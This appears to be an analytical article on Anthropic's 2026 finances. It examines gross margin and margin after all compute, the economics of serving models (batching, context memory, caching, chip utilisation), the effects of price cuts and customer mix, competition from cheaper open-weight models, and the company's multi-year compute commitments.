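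The 80% somewhat overstates how fast training loses its value. A new release does not always require a new training run from scratch. Sacra notes, for example, that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Customers also often switch to the newest model because it is available, not because they would otherwise have left. If Anthropic had released nothing all summer, many of them would presumably have kept using the spring's models, at least until a competitor offered something better. How much training Anthropic needs just to keep its present revenue therefore depends heavily on how fast its rivals are moving, which no accounting rule can capture.

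One compromise is to count the cost of earlier training against each period's revenue. The published figures allow a rough version. Anthropic spent about $2.05 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2025. For the fourth quarter, Tully gives the compute efficiency as 0.67 in one place and 0.69 in another, and either figure implies spending of about $3.0 billion against revenue of $2.04 billion. That makes about $5 billion for the second half of the year. If the gross margin for 2025 was 40%, as The Information reported, around $1.7 billion went to serving paying customers and $3.3 billion to training, research and free use.

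Charging that $3.3 billion to the following half-year gives:

Margin = 1 − (2.4 + 3.3) ÷ 16.3 = 65%

This estimate is crude because it relies on a leaked margin, assumes that all the research paid off exactly half a year later, and includes some free use. It is still probably a fairer measure than either 45% or 85% of what Anthropic's models earned in the first half after the cost of creating them.

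The 65% margin depends on growth. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost five times that of the previous six months, so the earlier training bill is small by comparison. If revenue and computing both leveled off, the previous half-year's training would cost as much as the current one's, and this margin would fall to the margin after all compute. Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third by Nolan's figures. The more it slows, the better Rolfes's measure describes what Anthropic earns from its models, though it is not a gross margin.

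## What does it cost Anthropic to run its models for customers?

Serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. That cost depends on what Anthropic pays for an hour of computing and how many tokens it can sell from that hour. In July, Rolfes estimated that a leading model costs $6 to $8 to run per million output tokens, compared with a list price of $25 for Claude Opus.

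### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in one parallel pass. In the second, it writes the answer. This is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes through the model.

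On every pass, the chips must fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. Modern AI chips calculate much faster than their memory can supply numbers, a limit called memory bandwidth, so they spend much of the writing stage waiting. Rolfes uses this limit to explain why the price per token is five times as high for writing as for reading with Opus, and six times as high with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. He attributes the gap to physics rather than a choice about margins. The difference in cost is physical, but a company can still set whatever ratio of prices it likes.

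Suppose a machine has eight chips whose memory can together deliver 25,000 gigabytes a second, and the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. The machine can read the weights at most 50 times a second, so a single user gets no more than 50 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chips calculate.

Fortunately for AI companies, one read of the weights can serve many users. If the machine handles 64 requests together, each pass produces 64 tokens instead of one, and total output rises from 50 to 3,200 tokens a second. Engineers call this batching. It has a large effect on cost:

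Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the machine costs $32 an hour:

| Requests handled together | Share of time in use | Million tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.18 | $178 |
| 64 | 100% | 11.5 | $2.78 |
| 64 | 40% | 4.6 | $6.94 |

The bottom row falls within Rolfes's range only because of the assumed 40%, so it doesn't confirm his estimate. The rent is realistic, though. In *Anthropic: Leadership and Scale*, a note for the investment research firm 22V Research, Peterson (2026) puts recent deals for Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million a year per megawatt. That is about $3.65 an hour for a chip that draws two kilowatts, including its supporting equipment.

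### Long conversations, agents and caching

Batching lets users share each read of the model's weights, but each user also needs separate memory. As the model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them for each new one. This store grows with the conversation, and the chips have to read it on every pass.

Suppose the eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 after the weights are loaded. If each conversation takes up two gigabytes, all 64 fit. If the conversations are ten times as long, only seven fit. The machine then produces at most 350 tokens a second, and the cost at full use rises from $2.78 to about $25 per million tokens, as much as Anthropic charges for them. Developers can compress the stored results, so the cost usually rises less than this.

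Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, make heavy use of long contexts. An agent might search a company's files, read what it finds, run a program, read the output and plan again. At each step the model processes the whole history so far. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 3,000 tokens, the final context is 60,000 tokens long, but the model processes 630,000 tokens in total. With 40 steps the total is almost four times as large, about 2.5 million. Rolfes adds that failed attempts multiply the bill again, because the agent has to repeat the work.

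Prompt caching removes most of this repetition. The provider keeps the intermediate results from one step and reuses them in the next, so the model processes only the new tokens. In the 20-step example, it would process 60,000 tokens instead of 630,000. Caching reduces the cost of long contexts but doesn't eliminate it, because the saved results take up storage between steps and the chips still have to read them while generating output.

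### Busy chips and idle ones

The rent on a chip is the same whether customers use it or not. In the table above, a token costs 2.5 times as much at 40% use as at full use, with the same model and chips. An AI company therefore wants its chips as busy as possible, but it also needs spare capacity for the busiest hours of the working day.

A company that trains its own models can run research on chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight. This saves money, but it also makes the gross margin depend partly on how the rent for shared chips is divided between serving customers and research.

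Using more of its chips' capacity seems to explain a lot of the improvement in Anthropic's gross margin. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus attributes the fall in computing costs relative to revenue to sales growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. Anthropic had contracted for the chips in advance and then found many more customers for them. More efficient software, which SemiAnalysis credited for much of the rise in margins, would have the same effect, since it also gets more tokens from each rented hour. But filling existing capacity can raise the margin only until all of it is in use.

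### How good is the $6 to $8 estimate?

Rolfes took $7, the midpoint of his range, and compared it with the list price of Claude Opus 4.8:

Margin = 1 − (7 ÷ 25) = 72%

The full range gives 68% to 76%. He presents the $6 to $8 as his own estimate and doesn't show the chip prices or speeds behind it. So the best way to test it is to see how much the result changes with other costs and prices.

The calculation leaves out input tokens. In the same note, Rolfes describes a typical agent task with 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. At Opus prices, the customer pays 60 cents, half for the input and half for the output. Writing the output costs 8.4 cents at $7 per million tokens. The margin on the task would be 86% if reading the input cost nothing, or 76% assuming it cost $1 per million tokens. Reading is cheap enough that leaving it out probably makes the margin estimate too low, although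 customers pay less than the full price for cached input.

Idle capacity and discounts, by contrast, lower the margin. Rolfes doesn't specify how busy he assumed the chips to be. If the $7 cost assumes constant use, and Anthropic's chips are busy 60% of the time, the true cost is $11.67 and the margin is 53%. A 20% discount lowers the price to $20, which gives a margin of 65% at the $7 cost. With both the idle time and the discount, the margin is 42%.

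Anthropic's actual gross margin of about 85% suggests that these drawbacks were smaller than the advantages, or that $7 was too high to begin with. The estimate may also have quickly become outdated, since Rolfes wrote that serving costs fall by a factor of two to three with each generation. One such drop would reduce $7 to between $2.33 and $3.50 and raise the margin at $25 to between 86% and 91%.

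A bigger weakness is that Rolfes applied the same cost, $7 per million output tokens, to every company's model. This gave a margin of 86% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sold at $50 per million output tokens, and −65% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which sold at $4.25. A smaller model has fewer weights to read and can cost much less to run, so Rolfes couldn't tell whether Meta was selling Muse Spark at a loss without knowing its size. Anthropic presents Mythos 5 as more capable than Opus 4.8, so it probably costs more to serve, and 86% is probably too high.

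### How could the same analyst publish both 72% and 44%?

The 72% margin is what remains after subtracting only the cost of running one model for customers, while the 44% margin is what remains after subtracting the cost of all of Anthropic's computing, so both can be true in the same month.

Peterson assumed that Anthropic would average two gigawatts of capacity across its whole fleet of chips in 2026, keep it 60% busy, and sell half of the tokens processed at an average of $1.75 per million, counting input and output together. That gives $45 billion in revenue. He did not compare this with the cost of computing, but at his price of $16 million per megawatt, the fleet would cost $32 billion a year. Half of that, $16 billion, would go to serving customers.

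Subtracting $16 billion from $45 billion leaves a gross margin of 64%, while subtracting the full $32 billion leaves 29%. The 35-point difference comes entirely from the half of the fleet that earns no revenue. Both margins are rough, because $16 million is the price of new Nvidia chips and Anthropic also uses older chips and other kinds.

Rolfes's two numbers imply the same even split between serving customers and other computing. A 72% gross margin means that serving customers takes 28 cents of each dollar of revenue, half of the 56 cents he used for all computing. Customers' actual share was about 27%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also puts their share at less than a third.

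The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, so inference took about 40% of the total. With revenue of $4.5 billion, that is a gross margin of 40% and a margin after all compute of −51%. The difference between the two margins is research computing as a share of revenue, which was about 90% in 2025 and 40% in the first half of 2026. The filing later implied a somewhat larger computing bill for 2025, about $7.4 billion instead of $6.8 billion.

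The gap is wider still at smaller developers. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax had $53 million of revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 and spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research computing. It had about 28% of its revenue left after inference costs, but its total computing bill was more than three times its revenue.

So Rolfes's two numbers are consistent, but he called both a gross margin, and only the 72% is close to what accountants mean by the term.

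### What sets the price of an hour?

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chips. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs were originally designed for graphics but can handle almost any AI work. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium, mainly for AI and rent them out through their clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years developing to assign work to the different chips. The company says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

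Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays for each type of chip. A cloud company that designs its own chips probably saves money because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Rolfes thinks this gives Google the best cost structure in the industry. How much of the saving reaches Anthropic depends on what Google charges, and Google also sells a competing model. Forlini notes that the filing lists this conflict as a risk, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Peterson expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027.

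The length of a contract also affects the price. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, it would have had to order its chips for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025, when its revenue was still below $1.4 billion a quarter. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion. Ordering enough capacity for 12-fold growth would have been reckless, and Anthropic evidently didn't do it, so it had to rent the rest at short notice.

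### The third quarter

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this short-term compute in the third quarter, slightly more than half of its $9.86 billion computing bill. According to the amended filing, as quoted by Rijo, this capacity costs "significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, and the total computing bill grew by $4.3 billion. The margin after all computing costs fell from about 52% to 42%.

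The $5.0 billion is the total Anthropic paid for the short-term capacity. Deutscher calls it a charge, which could make readers think Anthropic lost $5.0 billion by ordering too little. The loss is only the premium Anthropic paid for renting late, and the filing's wording doesn't include that figure.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the same capacity had cost less:

| Assumed reduction in the cost of short-term compute | Total computing ($ billion) | Margin after all compute |
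|---|---|---|
| None (actual) | 9.86 | 42% |
| 10% | 9.36 | 45% |
| 20% | 8.86 | 48% |
| 30% | 8.36 | 51% |

If short-term capacity had cost 30% less, Anthropic would have saved $1.5 billion and recovered about nine of the ten points of gross margin it lost. Explaining the entire decline would take a reduction of about 34%, meaning short-term capacity cost roughly 50% more than capacity under long contracts. "Significantly more" could mean a premium of 50% or of only 20%. At 20%, more than half of the decline would need another cause, such as a larger training run.

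Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed on both the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The loss is misleading because, without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes that charge and stock-based pay, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, as Nolan reports. That drop was much smaller than the ten-point fall in the margin after all compute, because other costs grew more slowly than sales.

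Renting the expensive capacity may well have been the right decision, even though it lowered the margin. Anthropic could have kept its margin higher by accepting only the work that fit on its cheapest chips, but it would have lost revenue from the customers it turned away and perhaps sent them to a competitor.

#### Rolfes's test

Computing costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. By the test Rolfes had set in June, the earlier improvement therefore resulted only from timing.

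He also seems to have been right to expect trouble from SpaceX's full price, which came to $3.75 billion for the quarter. Most of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute was probably SpaceX's. The contract runs until May 2029, but if Anthropic had classed it as a multi-year commitment, separate from the $5.0 billion, only $1.1 billion of the total would be left for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and everyone else. That is less than the $3.4 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first quarter, before it rented anything from SpaceX. The 90-day notice period would explain why Anthropic counts the contract as short-term.

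But the actual result fell between the two outcomes the test allows. Anthropic kept 14 of the 24 cents per dollar it had gained between the first and second quarters. Rolfes's illustration, in which half of the improvement lasted, was a better guide than his test.

Zitron's prediction was less accurate. If SpaceX's discount had explained the whole improvement, computing costs in the third quarter should have returned to their first-quarter level of about 72 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic would then have spent about $2.3 billion more than it did.

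### Replacing the short-term capacity

Through a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure becomes available. Forlini describes the program as essentially setting up its own data centers, although partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. The company began signing these purchase commitments and leases around the end of September 2026, too late to affect the third quarter.

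Anthropic could save money by paying fewer intermediaries. Peterson estimates that a building with power but no chips costs about $2 million a year per megawatt, compared with $16 million for fully equipped capacity from a cloud company. The other $14 million pays for the chips and networking, the staff who run them, and the cloud company's financing costs and profit. Anthropic can avoid paying some of that profit by dealing directly with chip suppliers and builders, but it must still pay for the chips, which are most of the cost.

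Cape Fear Advisors (2026) warn in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could lose its short-term capacity before replacement capacity is available. From January 2027, either party can give 90 days' notice to end the first SpaceX agreement, and from March either can do the same for a second, so Anthropic could lose all of that capacity by the end of May. Much of the capacity that might replace it comes later. Some of Anthropic's other planned capacity depends on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with termination rights, and Anthropic expects only about 2% of the spending on it to occur before October 2027.

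Even if SpaceX stays, the expensive part of the bill could grow before it shrinks. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. The margin after all compute could still return quickly to 52%, but only if the second agreement has better terms than the first or revenue grows enough to absorb both.

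When Anthropic signs a five-year lease, it also gives up the freedom to stop renting. Customers pay a premium for that freedom when they rent compute short-term. Anthropic has to pay for leased capacity even when it doesn't use it, so a lease that costs 30% less per hour than short-term rental saves money only if Anthropic uses more than 70% of the capacity.

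## How do Anthropic's prices and customer mix affect the margin?

In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20%. If the model still cost $7 per million output tokens to run, as Rolfes had estimated for an earlier version, the margin on those tokens would have fallen from 72% to 65%. The effect on the whole company is harder to calculate, because customers pay less than the list price for many tokens and some pay a flat monthly fee instead.

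### List prices and discounts

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates for its current models, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Reused (cached) input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.05 |

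Anthropic recently lowered most of these prices. Opus 5 cost $5 for input and $25 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, and Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Haiku, the cheapest model, had the steepest cut, from Haiku 4.5's prices of $1 and $5. Anthropic had also cut Opus from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25 in November 2025, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* attributed to growing price pressure.

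The cached rate matters a lot for agents, which reread their own history at every step. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a token for five minutes, then a small fraction of the normal price each time the token is reused. For Opus, the reuse price fell from 50 cents to 20 cents, a cut of 60% rather than 20%.

Take the earlier example of an agent that adds 3,000 tokens to its context in each of 20 steps. With caching, it stores 60,000 tokens and rereads 570,000. If it also writes 12,000 tokens of output, the customer pays:

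| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing input | $0.375 | $0.300 |
| Rereading input | $0.285 | $0.114 |
| Writing output | $0.300 | $0.240 |
| Total | $0.96 | $0.65 |

The customer saves 32% on the same number of tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure of about 40% for typical workloads, which includes savings from the new model using fewer tokens to finish tasks. In this example, using 12% fewer tokens would raise the saving to 40%.

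When a model needs fewer tokens for a task, Anthropic's revenue and serving cost fall together, so the margin stays about the same, although Anthropic earns fewer dollars per task. A lower price per token reduces revenue but not serving cost, so the margin falls.

Anthropic also charges half price for work that customers are willing to wait for, which it can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. At $10 per million output tokens and a $7 cost, the margin on this work alone would be only 30%, but it can still raise the overall margin. Suppose a machine costs $32 an hour and spends 40% of each hour producing 4.6 million tokens, which sell for $92 at full price. The margin is 65%. If half-price work fills another 40% of the hour, it brings in $46 more at no extra rent, and the margin rises to 77%. This holds as long as the discounted work doesn't replace work that customers would have paid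 full price for.

Some large customers also negotiate discounts, and Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts. But it charges 10% extra to keep processing in the United States and double for a faster version of Opus.

Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the margin on each one depends on how much they use Claude. Sacra lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and the Max plans, which have higher usage limits, at $100 and $200. At a cost of $7 per million output tokens, and ignoring input, a Pro subscriber who generates 200,000 tokens a month costs $1.40 to serve and leaves a 93% margin. One who generates three million tokens costs $21, more than the subscription brings in. Anthropic can contain such losses with usage limits. It mostly avoids them on its self-service enterprise plan, where customers pay $20 or more per seat plus API rates for what they use.

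### What does a price cut do to the margin?

If usage and costs stay the same, the effect of a price cut follows from the starting margin:

New margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 − price cut)

The lower the margin is to begin with, the more a cut hurts:

| Starting point | Margin before | Margin after a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin, first half of 2026 | 85% | 81% |
| Opus at $25 and a $7 serving cost | 72% | 65% |
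| Margin after all compute, third quarter of 2026 | 42% | 27% |

To return to a 72% gross margin at the new Opus price, Anthropic would have to cut the serving cost by 20%, from $7 to $5.60 per million tokens. Whatever the starting margin, the cost must fall by the same percentage as the price to restore it. Anthropic would then earn $14.40 per million tokens instead of $18, so it would need to sell 25% more tokens to make the same gross profit. If the cost stayed at $7, it would need to sell 38% more.

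A 20% cost reduction is plausible. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the model writes more than 30% faster than Opus 5. If each chip produces 30% more tokens an hour, each token costs 23% less. But a company can also speed up answers by processing fewer requests together, which makes each token more expensive, so the higher speed is only weak evidence of a lower cost.

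Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate, from the amended filing, that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The margin after all compute would have been about 44% instead of 42%, so lower prices explain roughly two of the ten points it lost that quarter. Their effect on the gross margin was probably less than one point.

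The fourth quarter should show a larger effect, because Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, nine days before the third quarter ended. Usage-based sales would have been about $13.4 billion in the third quarter if they made up their usual 79% of revenue. If Opus accounted for half of those sales, a share used here only for illustration, a 20% price cut would reduce revenue by $1.3 billion a quarter before any increase in usage. The cheaper cached input would reduce it further.

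Anthropic could have halved every price in the first half of 2026 and still had a gross margin of about 70%. The same cut would have lowered its margin after all compute costs from 45% to about −10%.

### Can usage outrun falling prices?

In the Morningstar interview, Rolfes argued that Anthropic could withstand falling prices if usage grew faster than prices fell. He called this the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may spend more on something after it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it. After a 20% price cut, revenue rises only if usage grows by more than 25%.

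His evidence came from Vercel, which hosts software for developers and runs a gateway that connects their applications to many companies' AI models. In July, the number of tokens passing through the gateway rose 59% and spending rose 37%, while the average price per token fell 13.6%.

These figures are a poor test of his argument, because they don't show what happens when an AI company cuts its prices. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price fell because customers sent more work to cheap models. It would have been nearly flat if they had kept June's mix of models. Vercel also values every request at list price, so its spending figures don't reflect negotiated discounts.

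The figures cover all AI companies, too. Anthropic's share of spending was 61% in June, as reported in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and 65.1% in July. Its share of tokens went from 32% to 29.8%. Combining these shares with the gateway's overall growth gives approximate changes for Anthropic and everyone else:

| July compared with June | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
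|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gateway | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |
| Anthropic | +48% | +46% | −1% |
| All other AI companies | +64% | +23% | −25% |

Anthropic's average price barely changed, so we can't tell from its growth that month whether usage grows faster than prices fall. The data are still encouraging for Anthropic because its models received about three-quarters of the gateway's additional spending while processing only about a quarter of the additional tokens. Many customers were evidently willing to keep paying for Claude when cheaper models were available.

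Even if Rolfes is right about revenue, the gross margin could still fall. For every $100 of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent about $15 on serving customers and $40 on other computing, which this margin excludes. If Anthropic's sales had changed by the same percentages as the whole gateway's, revenue would have risen to $137 and the number of tokens would have risen 59%. At the same cost per token, the cost of serving customers would also have risen 59%, to about $24. Gross profit would have increased from $85 to $113, but the gross margin would have slipped from 85% to 83%. To keep the margin at 85%, the cost per token would have had to fall as fast as the price.

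The margin after all compute, by contrast, would rise from 45% to 53% if the other $40 of computing stayed the same, because the research bill would be spread over more revenue. So Rolfes's argument works better for the margin he had estimated at 44% than for gross margin as accountants define it. But the argument depends on Anthropic restraining its other computing spending, and in the third quarter the total computing bill grew 77% while revenue grew 47%.

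### Do customers pay for tokens or finished work?

In his July note, Rolfes gave a better argument for Anthropic's pricing power. He thought that buyers should compare the cost of a completed task, including the cost of failed attempts:

Cost per completed task = (price of one attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure) ÷ chance of success

For Rolfes's typical agent task, one attempt costs 60 cents with Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. He assumed that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. A completed task then costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

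The result doesn't depend much on the $17 figure, because with the same success rates, Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24. Rolfes accepts that failures cost almost nothing in some kinds of work, such as drafting or internal search, and that the cheap model is the better choice there.

The comparison depends much more on the success rates, which Rolfes assumed rather than measured. Muse Spark would match Opus's cost per completed task if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. Rolfes gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs about 26 cents per attempt, an 88% success rate and calculated a cost of $2.62 per completed task, only six cents more than Opus.

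This closeness limits what Anthropic can charge. By Rolfes's formula, Opus could have cost almost six times as much before Muse Spark became the better choice, but only about 9% more before Gemini did. If Gemini were as reliable as Opus, Anthropic would have had to cut the Opus output price to about $11 to match it, and make a similar cut to the input price. At a $7 serving cost, that would leave a 36% margin.

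#### The August forecast

Rolfes wrote that a price cut of 15% or more on a flagship model by Anthropic or OpenAI before August 31 would mean the industry was in a price war and his reading was wrong. He gave a 70% chance that Anthropic would hold its price.

Anthropic did hold its price. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 launched in July at the same price as Opus 4.8, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept its base price of $10 and $50 on September 1. Anthropic cut the Opus price three weeks after the deadline, by more than Levytam's 15% threshold. At about the same time, OpenAI cut its API prices by 50% with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to a headline on iClarified, which also published his article.

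The forecast was correct, but the view behind it looks weaker than it did in August. The August 31 date was arbitrary, and Rolfes also wrote, without giving a date, that his verdict would fail if Anthropic cut its flagship prices. By his formula, the September cut lowers the cost of a completed task from $2.56 to $2.42, or about 5%. It would be strange for Anthropic to cut its price by a fifth for such a small benefit to customers, unless many of them look mainly at their token bill or a rival is about as reliable.

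A cheaper Opus can also draw customers away from Fable. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on important tests of agentic work, and that its output price is 60% lower. Customers who switch stay with Anthropic but pay much less per token.

Rolfes expects AI companies to start charging for each completed task. Anthropic would then absorb the cost of failed attempts, but it would keep the savings when a new model needs fewer tokens. With per-token pricing, those savings go to the customer.

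### Which customers are most profitable?

The filing's figures are far above the margins of 15% to 25% that Rolfes had guessed in June for high-volume API customers, and they allow a rough calculation of what usage-based sales must have earned. If these sales made up 79% of revenue in the first half, as they did over nine months, an 85% gross margin for the company requires these combinations:

| Margin on subscriptions | Margin needed on usage-based sales |
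|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 30% | 100% |

Usage-based customers as a group must therefore have had a margin of at least 81%, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 85% or more for the API. Subscriptions must have had a margin of at least 30%, because a lower one would mean that the cost of serving usage-based customers was negative. Anthropic may still have lost money on some heavy subscribers, but not on paid subscriptions as a whole.

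Rolfes's range for high-volume customers is too low for even the five largest as a group if the company's gross margin is 85%. Sacra reports that those five accounted for about 25% of nine-month revenue. If they had a 25% margin and everyone else cost nothing to serve, the company's gross margin would be 81%. To bring it to 85%, the top five would need a margin of at least 40%. Rolfes's range could apply only to a smaller group of customers or to particular kinds of work.

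Large API customers use the most computing, but they pay for every token, so heavy use doesn't reduce the margin unless the price of a token is close to its cost. These customers also have the most power to negotiate that price. Heavy use is more of a problem with subscriptions, where the fee stays the same however many tokens the customer uses.

The customer mix could still lower the margin. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its five largest customers, whose share of revenue fell to 21% in the third quarter, but losing one would leave it with unused capacity. Sacra cites the example of Spellbook, a legal software company that moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers.

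### Cheaper rivals

Complaints about the cost of Claude were common well before the September cut. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, said some open-source models were as good without the high price.

The models he meant are usually called open-weight models because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price, and this tends to push the price toward the cost of running the model. Anthropic doesn't face this kind of competition when it sells Claude, but its customers can switch if an open-weight model is good enough for their work. Kahn stresses that they are free to leave, and developers using Vercel's gateway can change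 models by editing one line of code.

Open-weight models have gained usage much faster than revenue. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, but they still received less than 9% of spending. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of usage in March to more than half. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that the shift to cheaper tokens reduced OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60%.

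Losing simple work to cheap models would not necessarily hurt Anthropic's margin, since that work probably sells at a low price. Competition for difficult work is more serious. Until June, open-weight models received less than 4% of gateway spending, but that share more than doubled in July. Vercel attributes almost all of the increase to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two Chinese models for long agent tasks. GLM 5.2 launched at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share also rose that month, while Google's fell the most, so these models had not yet taken much revenue from Claude.

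Vercel also noted in July that Anthropic had no model at the bottom of the market. Haiku 4.5 cost just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, compared with a sixteenth for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so customers who wanted very cheap tokens had to use other companies' models. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which is close to V4 Flash's July price. Anthropic can now keep some of those customers, but it charges only $0.50 per million output tokens for Haiku 5.5 and would have to serve them for 15 cents or less to earn a 70% margin.

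Not all prices for the strongest models have fallen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google scheduled a price increase for Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, when its introductory rates would end. The new price, $4 for input and $20 for output, is the same as Anthropic's price for Opus 5.5.

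## How much has Anthropic committed to pay, and when?

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $900.9 billion, with payments running through 2045. Nearly all of the money is for computing, including buildings and power for the chips. The figure comes from the second amendment to the company's S-1, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes. The first amendment, filed eight days earlier, gave a total of $895.4 billion. The October filing had left the total blank, as Rijo points out, so the first journalists to report on the contracts had to add them up.

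### When the payments fall due

Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. It expects substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. (In the first amendment, the two nearer figures were $69.8 billion and $447.5 billion.) Subtraction gives the amount for each period:

| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
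|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |
| Total | 900.9 | |

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments for the first year are 1.8 times that rate, and those for roughly the next three years average three times that rate.

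In September, Rolfes told Lauricella that the commitments extended to 2030–32, but the last payments are due about 13 years later, and half of the total is due after 2030. No public schedule existed when Rolfes spoke, and his range is close to the 2033 end dates of the Google and Microsoft contracts.

The error weakens his argument less than its size suggests, because the annual payments are much higher before 2031 than after, and the later payments are less certain. If Anthropic spreads its minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly over each contract, only about $118 billion of it falls after 2030. Most of the remaining $331 billion must then be leases, some of which may never take effect.

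In the $900.9 billion total, a dollar due in 2045 also counts the same as a dollar due next year. Discounted at 9%, the rate Anthropic pays on one of its financing agreements, the payments are worth about $550 billion today, assuming they are spread evenly within each period.

### The main contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic has promised the three largest cloud companies. Zinner describes the terms for leaving those contracts and the SpaceX agreements.

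| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, and for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
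| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

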